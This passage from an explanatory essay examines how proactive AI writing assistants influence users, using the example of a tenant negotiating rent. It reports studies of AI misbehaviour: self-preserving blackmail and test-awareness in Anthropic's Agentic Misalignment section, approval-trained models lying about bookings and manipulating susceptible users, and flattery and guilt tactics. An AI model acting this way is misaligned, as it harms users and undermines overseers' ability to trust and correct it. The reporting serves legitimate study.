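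People also resist suggestions that go against firm expectations. Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, had 414 people write short stories, some with a keyboard that suggested single words. Suggestions that went against stereotypes, such as making a president a woman, sometimes led to more stories that did the same. But writers overrode these suggestions much more often than ones that fitted a stereotype. Stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario.

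A tenant who had already decided to pay no more than 1,230 might ignore a suggestion of 1,250 just as easily. Ana is probably more open to influence because she doesn't know what a fair rent would be. Her assistant also writes whole replies, and Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which longer suggestions influenced opinions more than short ones. But she has much more at stake than the participants in the 2023 experiment, who earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work. That gives her a good reason to think carefully, though she may not have time if she is answering between two meetings.

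None of these experiments followed people through months of regular use. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they caused was probably temporary. Repeated exposure might strengthen the effect, or people might learn to ignore suggestions, and there are signs of both. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, writers dismissed most rejected suggestions within half a second, but they accepted 15.9% of suggestions in the last third of a task, up from 9.2% in the first. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

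Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change an election result. Small shifts could matter in a close vote, but only if many voters received suggestions that leaned the same way, and the effect lasted until election day and changed how they voted. The experiments measured participants' answers to a survey soon after they wrote.

Much of the evidence also comes from one circle of researchers. Naaman is an author of both opinion experiments and of the studies by Bhat, Hohenstein and Agarwal. That is no reason to doubt the results, and Baumler and Daumé cite work by another team, Dhillon and colleagues, that also found suggestions can influence opinions. But more replications by independent groups would help, especially with current models, since these experiments used models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o.

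A field study could randomly assign consenting users of a real assistant to different settings for several months. Some would see suggestions immediately, some only after typing a first line, and some not at all. The researchers would need to log all suggestions shown, including ignored ones, and compare them with what people sent. They would also need to record results, such as the rent Ana agreed to, and survey people again weeks after switching the suggestions off. Recipients would have to take part too, since an assistant can change how they respond.

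Such a study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, and about 1,600 for an effect half that size. These numbers are small for a product with millions of users, but outside researchers would need the provider's cooperation.

The hardest thing to measure is what people would have done without the suggestion. The researchers could ask Ana what she plans to offer before the three replies appear, but the question would make her think first and might weaken the effect they want to measure. They could address this by asking only a random selection of users, on only some occasions, and checking whether those who were asked made different choices.

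## Advice that goes beyond what the user could work out alone

Ana negotiates her rent about once a year, while her landlord negotiates with every tenant. The model behind her assistant was trained on far more letters, guides and complaints about rent than either of them will ever read. It can also search years of her email in seconds. The best evidence on how useful this kind of help is comes from customer support, where companies record every conversation and how it ended.

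### Live suggestions at work

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Starting in late 2020, the company gave 1,636 of them an AI assistant that followed the chat and suggested replies. Only the worker could see the suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations, labeled by how they turned out and whether a top performer had handled them.

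The workers received the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. On average, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36%, and people with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour than before, and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Managers decided who got the tool first, which could have distorted the comparison, but the gains were similar among 22 workers the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot.

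*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports a large four-week trial in early 2024 at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. About half of 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job were randomly assigned an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Workers with the assistant identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster, and their ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But the assistant didn't help them solve more problems, since the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, normally about 38%, didn't change. Similarly, a prompt and courteous reply from Ana might please her landlord and still leave her paying 1,320.

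At Alibaba, the top fifth of workers got worse. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers came back. These workers used the suggestions less than others and were more sceptical of them, so blind trust probably doesn't explain the decline. Workers handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the tool, they spent longer in other chats before returning to the customer. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had been working well.

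Outages of the software company's tool let Brynjolfsson and colleagues test whether workers had learned from it. During outages one month after workers first got the tool, they handled chats hardly any faster than before they had it. After three months, they were clearly faster even without suggestions. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start improved, but those who had mostly ignored them did not. The researchers call these estimates noisy. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, and the data covered only how long a chat lasted, not whether the worker solved the problem.

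Still, live advice can plausibly teach. Support workers try a suggestion, see how the customer reacts, and repeat this a few minutes later. Ana has less to learn from, because she gets only one reply from her landlord and never finds out what he would have said to 1,230.

### Following advice that is hard to check

At the software company, the tool shortened chats by 15% on the problems a worker had met least often and by 10% on the most familiar ones. Advice is most useful where the user knows least, which is also where she is least able to spot a mistake. A worker who has reset a thousand passwords will notice a wrong instruction for that task, but she probably won't notice one for deducting child support from wages if she has never set that up.

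Users can easily check some advice that they would have struggled to find themselves. If the assistant discovers that Ana's lease fixes the rent until next summer, it can show her the clause to read for herself. The support tool similarly linked to the company's technical documentation. But if the assistant tells Ana that landlords usually settle for half the increase they ask for, she has nothing to compare that with and can only decide whether to trust it.

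Suppose the assistant gives the right advice in 90% of Ana's decisions, while she would be right in 70% on her own. If she always follows it, she is right 90% of the time. If she is uneasy about this and overrides it at random in a fifth of cases, she is right in

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%.

She would override the advice in 20 out of 100 decisions. The advice would be right in about 18 of those, and she would lose 5.4 correct decisions by using her own judgement instead. It would be wrong in the other two, where she would gain only 1.4 correct decisions.

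Overriding the assistant helps Ana only if she can tell which advice to reject. The advice she rejects has to be right less than 70% of the time, because that is how often she is right alone. So more than 30% of the suggestions she rejects must be bad, which is over three times the overall rate. If she rejects 20 out of 100, she has to catch six of the ten bad ones to break even, and catching eight would raise her score to 92%. This assumes that she is right 70% of the time whichever suggestions she rejects. In reality, she would do better where she knows something the assistant doesn't, such as her plan to leave in spring, and worse where the subject is new to her.

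So Ana does better on average by deferring, and telling her to trust her instincts more would be a mistake. But if she always defers, nobody catches the remaining 10% of errors. She is also unprotected if an update makes the advice less accurate or the provider starts using it to serve someone else's aims. If the advice's accuracy for her fell to 60%, she would do worse by following it than by deciding alone, and she would have no answers of her own to check it against.

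Ana could write down her own answer before following the advice, which would take time but wouldn't make her decisions less accurate. On yes-or-no questions, if their errors were unrelated, she and the assistant would disagree 34% of the time while the advice was 90% accurate and 46% of the time after its accuracy fell to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, she would need to record about 260 decisions before the drop in accuracy and 260 after it. No tenant makes that many important decisions with one assistant. Someone who could compare the advice given to thousands of users would notice the drop much sooner, so outside monitoring would protect Ana better than her own vigilance.

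### Whether skills fade

Knowing which suggestions to reject takes skill, and a person who always follows advice may lose that skill. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can analyze the live video and draw a box around any possible growth, so doctors, like Ana, get advice they didn't ask for while they work.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations they did without AI. If the AI caused this drop, it made the doctors about a fifth worse at finding adenomas on their own.

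But the study only compared the periods before and after the AI was introduced, with no comparison group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for example if doctors started reserving the AI for people they thought likely to have growths. Seasonal or other trends could also have contributed. Even without these problems, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points because of chance. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill this way.

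A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a less established measure than adenoma detection. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after it was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures were about the same. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout.

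Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured how well they did without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would be less reassuring for people who keep using an assistant than for those who give it up. Ana is closer to the Polish doctors if she answers most messages with help and then has to handle a phone call alone.

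The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest effect, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. These doctors might have been expected to improve with practice, so an unchanged score could mean they learned less than they otherwise would have, although the researchers found no clear effect of time itself.

Ana has little negotiating skill to lose, but relying on the assistant could keep her from becoming good at it. The outages at the software company suggest that people can learn from following suggestions, but those workers had hundreds of customers to practise with. Ana may need to understand why the assistant proposed 1,250 to learn anything from sending it.

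### Handing over decisions to Claude

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that someone with satellite navigation loses little by forgetting how to steer by the stars. They argue that the loss matters when people need the skill to see their situation accurately, to judge what is important to them, or to act on that judgement. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

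Sharma and McCain, working at Anthropic, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe" for each of the three problems. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, it mostly rated the potential for harm. For example, asking Claude to decide whether a partner is a good person would count, even if Claude's answer was wise. Another step grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

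More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that the human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would still count as agreement. The rates are therefore better treated as rough estimates.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe problems, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The overall rate is low partly because so many people use Claude to write code. A communication assistant would be used much more for relationships.

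In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude wrote complete messages, with emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. The users seemed to send them nearly unchanged. In 0.018% of all conversations, there were signs that someone had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. The signs were often statements of regret. According to the summaries, people who had sent such messages to partners or relatives said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These quotations illustrate the complaints but are not the users' exact words. The true rate of regret is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

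In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were lower than average when people had acted against their values, but higher when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't realised it was false. A provider that trained its assistant only on such ratings might make these problems worse. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, Anthropic's own system for scoring answers during training neither favoured nor discouraged the risky answers.

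These problems also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings changed.

These people had asked Claude what to do. An assistant like Ana's offers a finished message to someone who hasn't asked for one, which could lead more people to send words they don't mean. Desperate requests for a script could also be less common, since much of the assistant's work would be routine email. Nobody has published a comparable study of communication assistants.

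### The Whispering Earring

Most of the worries so far would disappear if the advice were always right and nobody regretted taking it. In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander explores whether anything would still be wrong, through a short story about a magical earring that whispers advice to its wearer. The advice serves only her happiness and is always better than what she would have come up with on her own. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following it.

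The earring's first whisper to every wearer is "Better for you if you take me off", which it never repeats. It initially advises only on major decisions, then on bedtimes and breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements, which the wearer learns to carry out by reflex. She becomes rich, successful and much loved. After her death, the priests who prepare her body find that the parts of her brain responsible for thought have wasted away.

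The story's argument is roughly that the wearer has good reason to follow the advice at each decision, because it serves her aims better than her own judgement would. But if she always follows it, she ends up making no choices herself. If choosing is part of what makes a life good, and not just a way to get other good things, then she has lost something that success can't replace, even though each decision was sensible. The loss is hard to avoid because, once she has ignored the earring's first whisper, which is to take it off, she would never do better on any particular decision by rejecting its advice.

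In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill defended the key premise. He granted that a person who let others choose his plan of life might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asked, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

One of the story's first readers rejected the premise, asking why it matters who is living a life if that life is happy and successful. Scott Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a parasite that ate her brain, took over her goals and then lived her life better than she could. Someone who would refuse cares about more than how well the life goes.

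*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of “The Whispering Earring”* offers a more careful defence of the earring. Its author argues that anything able to reproduce his behaviour, memories, goals and values must contain a detailed model of him, and that such a model would be him in most of the ways he cares about. On this view, the wearer has moved into the earring rather than been replaced by it. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version objected that the earring achieves the wearer's goals by making better decisions than she would have made. Something that reliably chooses differently from her is hard to count as her. The objection seems right for ordinary advice, because if Ana's assistant negotiates better than she would, it is not negotiating as her.

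Another early reader complained that the wasted brain makes the story too easy, because anyone would refuse an earring that did that. He imagined glasses that change how things look instead. Good business partners would look trustworthy, swindlers would look like swindlers, and salad would taste wonderful. The wearer would make every choice herself and could turn the effect up or down, so it is much harder to say what she has lost. The assistants now on sale are also more like the glasses than the earring, because they affect which options people notice and how attractive those options seem, rather than giving orders.

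Real assistants, unlike the earring, are also often wrong. The same LessWrong reader suggested that a better metaphor for today's language models is an earring that makes worse decisions than its wearer but saves her the trouble of thinking. Mistakes and unchecked advice are the more urgent problem for now, but engineers can reduce both, and the question raised in the story becomes more pressing as they do.

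### Experts, tools and the choice to delegate

People have always relied on advice they couldn't have worked out or checked themselves. Patients follow their doctors' advice, and almost no drivers can verify their maps. If this reliance doesn't diminish them, it isn't obvious why relying on an AI assistant would.

This reply works well when the advice is about how to reach a goal the person has already chosen. If Ana has decided to stay and pay as little as she can, she loses nothing important by letting a better negotiator choose the wording. The reply is also strongest when others check the expert on her behalf. Sharma and colleagues note that doctors have great power over their patients, which is why medicine requires ethical training and treats autonomy as a central principle. A tenant's lawyer has a professional duty to her and could lose the right to practise for secretly helping the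 landlord. Communication assistants have few comparable safeguards so far.

The comparison with a doctor is weakest on scope, because a doctor advises on health during appointments, while an assistant can advise Ana on her rent, her friendships and what to say to her sister, all on the same day. She could come to rely on one source for decisions she used to discuss with several people who disagreed with one another.

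Another reply is that choosing to delegate is an exercise of autonomy. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in 1988 that autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. So a person can follow someone else's directions autonomously if, on reflection, she wants to. Sharma and colleagues take a similar view and don't count deference as a harm in itself. One early reader of the story proposed to delegate in this way, wearing the earring a day or two a week and taking it off for a month if it ever told him to do something he could see no plausible reason for.

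Someone who plans to follow advice they couldn't have worked out alone must still be able to recognise a plausible reason, which a person who had worn an advising device all their life could not do. Delegation remains the user's own choice as long as she decided what to hand over, can still judge roughly how it is going, and could take it back. Many users of proactive assistants never decided what to hand over, because the software began suggesting replies without being asked. Mill thought that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because that choice would end all later ones. Nothing an assistant does today is that final, but a person who hasn't written a difficult message alone for ten years may find it hard to start again.

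Some goals also can't be delegated, because the point is to do the thing oneself. Another reader observed that he could play better chess by asking a computer for every move, but that it would be boring or cheating. Doing it oneself is also part of the point of an apology or a condolence letter. It matters much less in a rent negotiation, so Ana could reasonably let her assistant handle the whole exchange. But the assistant would have to guess what she cares about to decide whether 50 a month is worth an argument with someone she sees on the stairs every week.

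## How advice can turn into manipulation

Suppose Ana's assistant puts "accept" at the top of her three replies and explains that good flats are going quickly and the landlord wants an answer by Friday. Both statements may be true. If she agrees to pay 1,320, she may have followed honest advice that turned out badly, or the assistant may have manipulated her, and she would see the same words in both cases. Manipulation influences people by getting round their judgement, and it is typically hidden and serves someone else's aim.

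### Two accounts applied to one suggestion

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation by AI in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses mainly on systems that manipulate people even though their designers never wanted them to.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the score it receives in training. If the provider rewards exchanges that end quickly, Ana's assistant has an incentive to hurry her, because "accept" settles the matter at once. It may not act on that incentive, which is why Carroll and colleagues treat intent separately. In their sense, a system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as planning towards an objective, whether or not it has a mind. One could test for intent by seeing what the assistant does when Ana stops responding to time pressure. If it switches to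 another argument for accepting, it would seem to be aiming at her acceptance. If it keeps mentioning how fast flats go, it is probably just repeating something people often write about rent.

Covertness is the degree to which Ana is unaware of how the assistant is trying to change her behaviour. She can read the sentence about Friday but can't see the reward for speed.

Whether the suggestion harmed Ana is hard to judge because the answer depends on the comparison. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Without an assistant, Ana might have accepted 1,320 anyway, in which case the suggestion cost her nothing. Compared with an assistant that had no reason to hurry her, it may have cost her 70 a month. The second comparison seems fairer, since a lawyer who secretly worked for the landlord couldn't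 defend himself by saying that his client would have done no better alone.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) starts from methods instead. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision. The mechanisms it lists include flattery, false authority and threats, but the most relevant ones for Ana change the choices in front of her. The assistant could place "accept" in the text box, ready to send. It could compare 1,320 with a flat across town that costs 1,500, or add a fourth reply so aggressive that accepting looks moderate. It could also leave out the friend's text without showing her anything false.

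El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm from its outcome. If the landlord really was about to offer the flat to someone else, hurrying Ana might have saved her home, but it would still have bypassed her judgement. Honest persuasion can also lead to a bad outcome when the facts are incomplete. Real conversations often mix honest persuasion with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

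Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat hiddenness as central. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) object in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a guilt trip can manipulate someone who sees what is happening, though they still expect influence to be more manipulative, on average, the more hidden it is. Hidden influence is also the greater worry with an assistant, because a user who notices a guilt trip can switch the feature off. Lachman (2026) makes a similar point in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, noting that a used-car salesman's motive is obvious and the customer can walk away.

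The two accounts require different evidence. An outsider could use screenshots to find a preselected reply or a missing fact, but only someone with access to the training process could find that the system was rewarded for speed.

### Rosenberg's control loop

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, is more concerned with what the system does after making a suggestion than with any single suggestion. In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) describes a system that tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics, and repeats. He compares this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature of a house and turns the heating up or down to reach a target. In his comparison, the user corresponds to the house and a sponsor's aim to the target temperature.

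In Ana's case, the assistant might first suggest accepting because of the deadline. She opens the draft and deletes it. The next message mentions the cost of moving, and she spends longer on that one, so on Thursday evening the assistant brings up moving costs again, this time with a figure. Each message could be mild and accurate even though the assistant is using them to find out what influences her.

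Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, adds a list of the user's disadvantages. For example, the platform can learn over months which tactics work on a person, while the person learns nothing comparable about the platform. He argues in VentureBeat's *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes — but daily whispers?* that people who rely all day on a helpful voice from a wearable device may not notice when it shifts from assisting them to influencing them. He wants regulators to ban these loops and to make AI agents disclose when they are promoting something.

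Rosenberg founded and runs an AI company, according to VentureBeat's *Louis Rosenberg, Unanimous A.I*, so he has a commercial interest in the field. He has also been thinking about this technology since at least 2005, when he filed a patent application on conversational advertising that his 2023 paper cites. He argues from an engineering analogy and reports no experiment that shows such a loop at work.

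One weakness of the analogy is that a thermostat measures temperature accurately and heating reliably raises it, while an assistant gets signals such as a long pause or a deleted draft, which could mean many things. The assistant also can't observe how Ana would have reacted to different words. ChatMuse, the prototype that scored its advice by how long the wearer looked at it, used this kind of feedback loop, with mixed results across six groups.

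A general ban would also prohibit a lot of useful software. A language tutor that notices a pupil's confusion and tries another explanation goes through the same four steps, as does an assistant that learns that Ana likes short emails, but their target is different. In 2023 Rosenberg proposed banning loops "for persuasive purposes", which is better, but a regulator would have to find out what the provider's system is optimising. Carroll and colleagues remark that systems have more opportunity to manipulate when they optimise over many steps, so a simpler safeguard would be for the provider to score each suggestion on its own merits and never on whether the user eventually gave in.

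### When somebody else pays

A landlord might try to steer the assistant by hiding instructions in his email, but the provider can also build in an aim against the user, most obviously by taking money. Let u be the user's gain from a suggestion, s the payment a sponsor makes if she follows it, and λ (lambda) the weight the provider gives to that payment. The assistant ranks suggestions by

u + λs.

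Suppose Ana gains 70 by proposing a rent of 1,250 and nothing by accepting the full increase, and a letting firm pays the assistant's provider 100 for each tenant who accepts. If λ is the weight the assistant gives the provider's income relative to Ana's, proposing scores 70 and accepting scores 100λ, so the assistant recommends accepting once λ exceeds 0.7. A provider that valued its own income as much as Ana's would therefore advise her to pay the full increase.

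The threshold depends heavily on how the provider estimates u. She would save 70 in one month but 840 over a year, and using the yearly figure, λ would have to exceed 8.4 before the assistant recommended "accept". But if the landlord has only an even chance of agreeing and she otherwise pays 1,320, her expected gain in the first month is 35 and the threshold falls to 0.35. A provider could give payments a modest weight and still favour the sponsor by counting only the first month.

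The formula also limits the damage, because the assistant chooses the sponsored option only when the user's loss is smaller than λs. With λ at 0.1 and a payment of 100, Ana loses at most 10 by following the advice, by the provider's own estimate. The bias then affects close calls, where users are least likely to notice it, and many people each lose a little. The bias can also arise without anyone writing λ into the software. If a provider tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one that earns most, it may select one that favours sponsors without anyone having decided to favour them.

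Advertising in AI products grew fast in 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers have used ChatGPT since ads were introduced early in the year, and that ads now run in 89 countries. By September, the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). A language model works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places the ad, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* reports that in most campaigns the advertiser pays per click or bids for a particular outcome. OpenAI's income from those campaigns therefore depends on what users do, as the provider's does in Ana's example.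 OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced better tools for measuring what ads achieve.

OpenAI has so far kept these ads out of its proactive assistant. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) reports that they appear only on the Free and Go plans, whereas dots require at least a Plus subscription. OpenAI also promised in January 2026 that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, meaning λ should be zero for everything outside the ad. Ana couldn't check that, but an auditor could give the system the same emails with and without a paying sponsor and compare the replies. OpenAI has also been testing business-sponsored agents with selected US advertisers since September. Anthropic pledged in February to keep ads out of Claude.

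Google has moved closer to using private messages to choose ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* describes ads that Google is testing in AI Mode, its conversational search, for people who have connected apps such as Gmail. In March, Google said it showed these users no ads. It now says on its help page that it won't base ads "directly" on the inbox, but may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from connected apps to choose them. Advertisers can't see the apps, and Google excludes sensitive topics such as health and religion. Still, a note that Ana is negotiating her rent could presumably lead to an ad for a removal firm. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*, Google labels the ads "Sponsored" and says people click on sponsored products in AI Mode about as often as on unsponsored ones.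 This may be because the ads are useful or because people pay little attention to the label.

Less is publicly known about commissions. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for each sale and said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered this checkout. OpenAI disclosed this preference, which was small and mattered when merchants were otherwise closely matched. There is no public evidence that any provider sells the content or order of suggested replies.

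In *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024), Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argue that companies which now sell people's attention will come to sell their intentions, meaning knowledge of what someone is about to decide and the chance to steer the decision. A social network may know that Ana rents a flat, but her assistant knows that she has to decide about this flat by Friday and has seen a lower price. Much of their evidence is what companies were saying and building at the time, such as OpenAI's request in 2023 for data that expresses human intention. The first half of their forecast has since largely come true, because companies now choose ads by inferring what people want from conversations. The second half, in which apparently neutral advice steers people for the highest bidder, remains a prediction.

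### Training on the user's approval

An assistant can also develop aims that conflict with its user's interests, even if no one pays for this. Providers often train models to give answers that people rate highly. If some users like being misled, this training rewards the model for misleading them.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training a model on user approval can teach it to manipulate users. They trained small models on approval from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the model learned to claim that it had made bookings when the booking system had failed. In another, it encouraged harmful habits that users wanted to hear defended. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving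 well with everyone else. At that rate, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of finding none with a susceptible user. Extra safety training and an AI judge that filtered bad answers helped in some settings, but in others they made the manipulation subtler.

This work shows what approval training can do in principle, but the models are old, the users were artificial, and commercial providers mix approval with many other signals. A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of its release because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

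Later in 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also had participants discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that Claude's users gave above-average ratings to many conversations with potential for harm.

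An assistant trained to please Ana would push her in a different direction from one influenced by the letting firm's money. If she is angry about the rent increase, it might tell her the landlord is being greedy and draft a sharp reply. She would enjoy sending it, but might have to find another flat as a result.

Some companies benefit when users spend more time with a product, as well as when they approve of it. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells to AI companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something, two of the emotional appeals Lachman warns of. In experiments, such replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. A companion app has much more reason to do this than an app that answers email, but the finding is unusual in this literature because it comes from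 products on the market.

### Tests with a model that reads company email

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested whether models would act against the people they work for. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email at a fictional company. The messages show that an executive plans to replace the model that afternoon and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

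The setup was highly artificial, as Anthropic stressed. The researchers put the threat and the secret close together in a handful of emails and closed off gentler ways for the model to respond. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (7%). Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have criticised work of this kind for relying on striking anecdotes and weak controls, much as early research on ape language did.

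Anthropic reported in 2026 that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. But newer models often recognise when they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some evaluations. A perfect score could therefore partly reflect a model behaving well because it recognised the test.

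In the blackmail test, a model with access to private email and a goal that conflicted with a man's plans searched the messages for something to use against him. It would be far-fetched to conclude that Ana's assistant might blackmail her, but the same tendency could appear in a less obvious way. If a friend recommended a rival product, for instance, the assistant could leave that message out of her morning summary. The blackmail test doesn't measure this, so a score of zero on it is little evidence that an assistant won't do it.

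### What persuasion experiments have found

Slanted advice does little damage if people ignore it. The largest study of whether AI can change minds is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained specifically for persuasion, and up to 27% more persuasive when given better instructions. A version that combined the most effective methods shifted people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive models worked mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

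In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026, not yet peer reviewed), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In half of these chats, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt or false urgency, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone.

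In the policy chats, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. So if a provider gave its assistant a sponsor's goal without telling it to manipulate users, the assistant might still use these tactics in about one reply in eleven.

However, on most measures, the model changed people's views and behaviour about as much without the instruction to manipulate as with it. People changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, perhaps because these appeals put them off, or because the model used them when someone was already resisting. The model's advantage over the cards was clearest on investments, where people with either version were more likely to reverse their choice and to stake bonus money on it. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less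 than the cards did. Ana's decision is closer to the investment task, since it involves money and a subject she knows little about.

AI companies disagree about how closely to monitor this risk. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

All three of these studies tested chatbots that argue a case in a conversation people had agreed to have, not an assistant that suggests replies in the middle of someone's correspondence. Two other experiments come closer because the AI posed as a helper. Sahand Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser. In the financial decisions, 36% moved towards the harmful option with a neutral adviser and 62% with one that had a hidden aim. Giving the latter established psychological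 tactics added nothing, which fits the DeepMind result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people choose a book using either ordinary search results or a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. About 61% chose a sponsored title with the chatbot and 22% with search. Most people didn't notice the promotion, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

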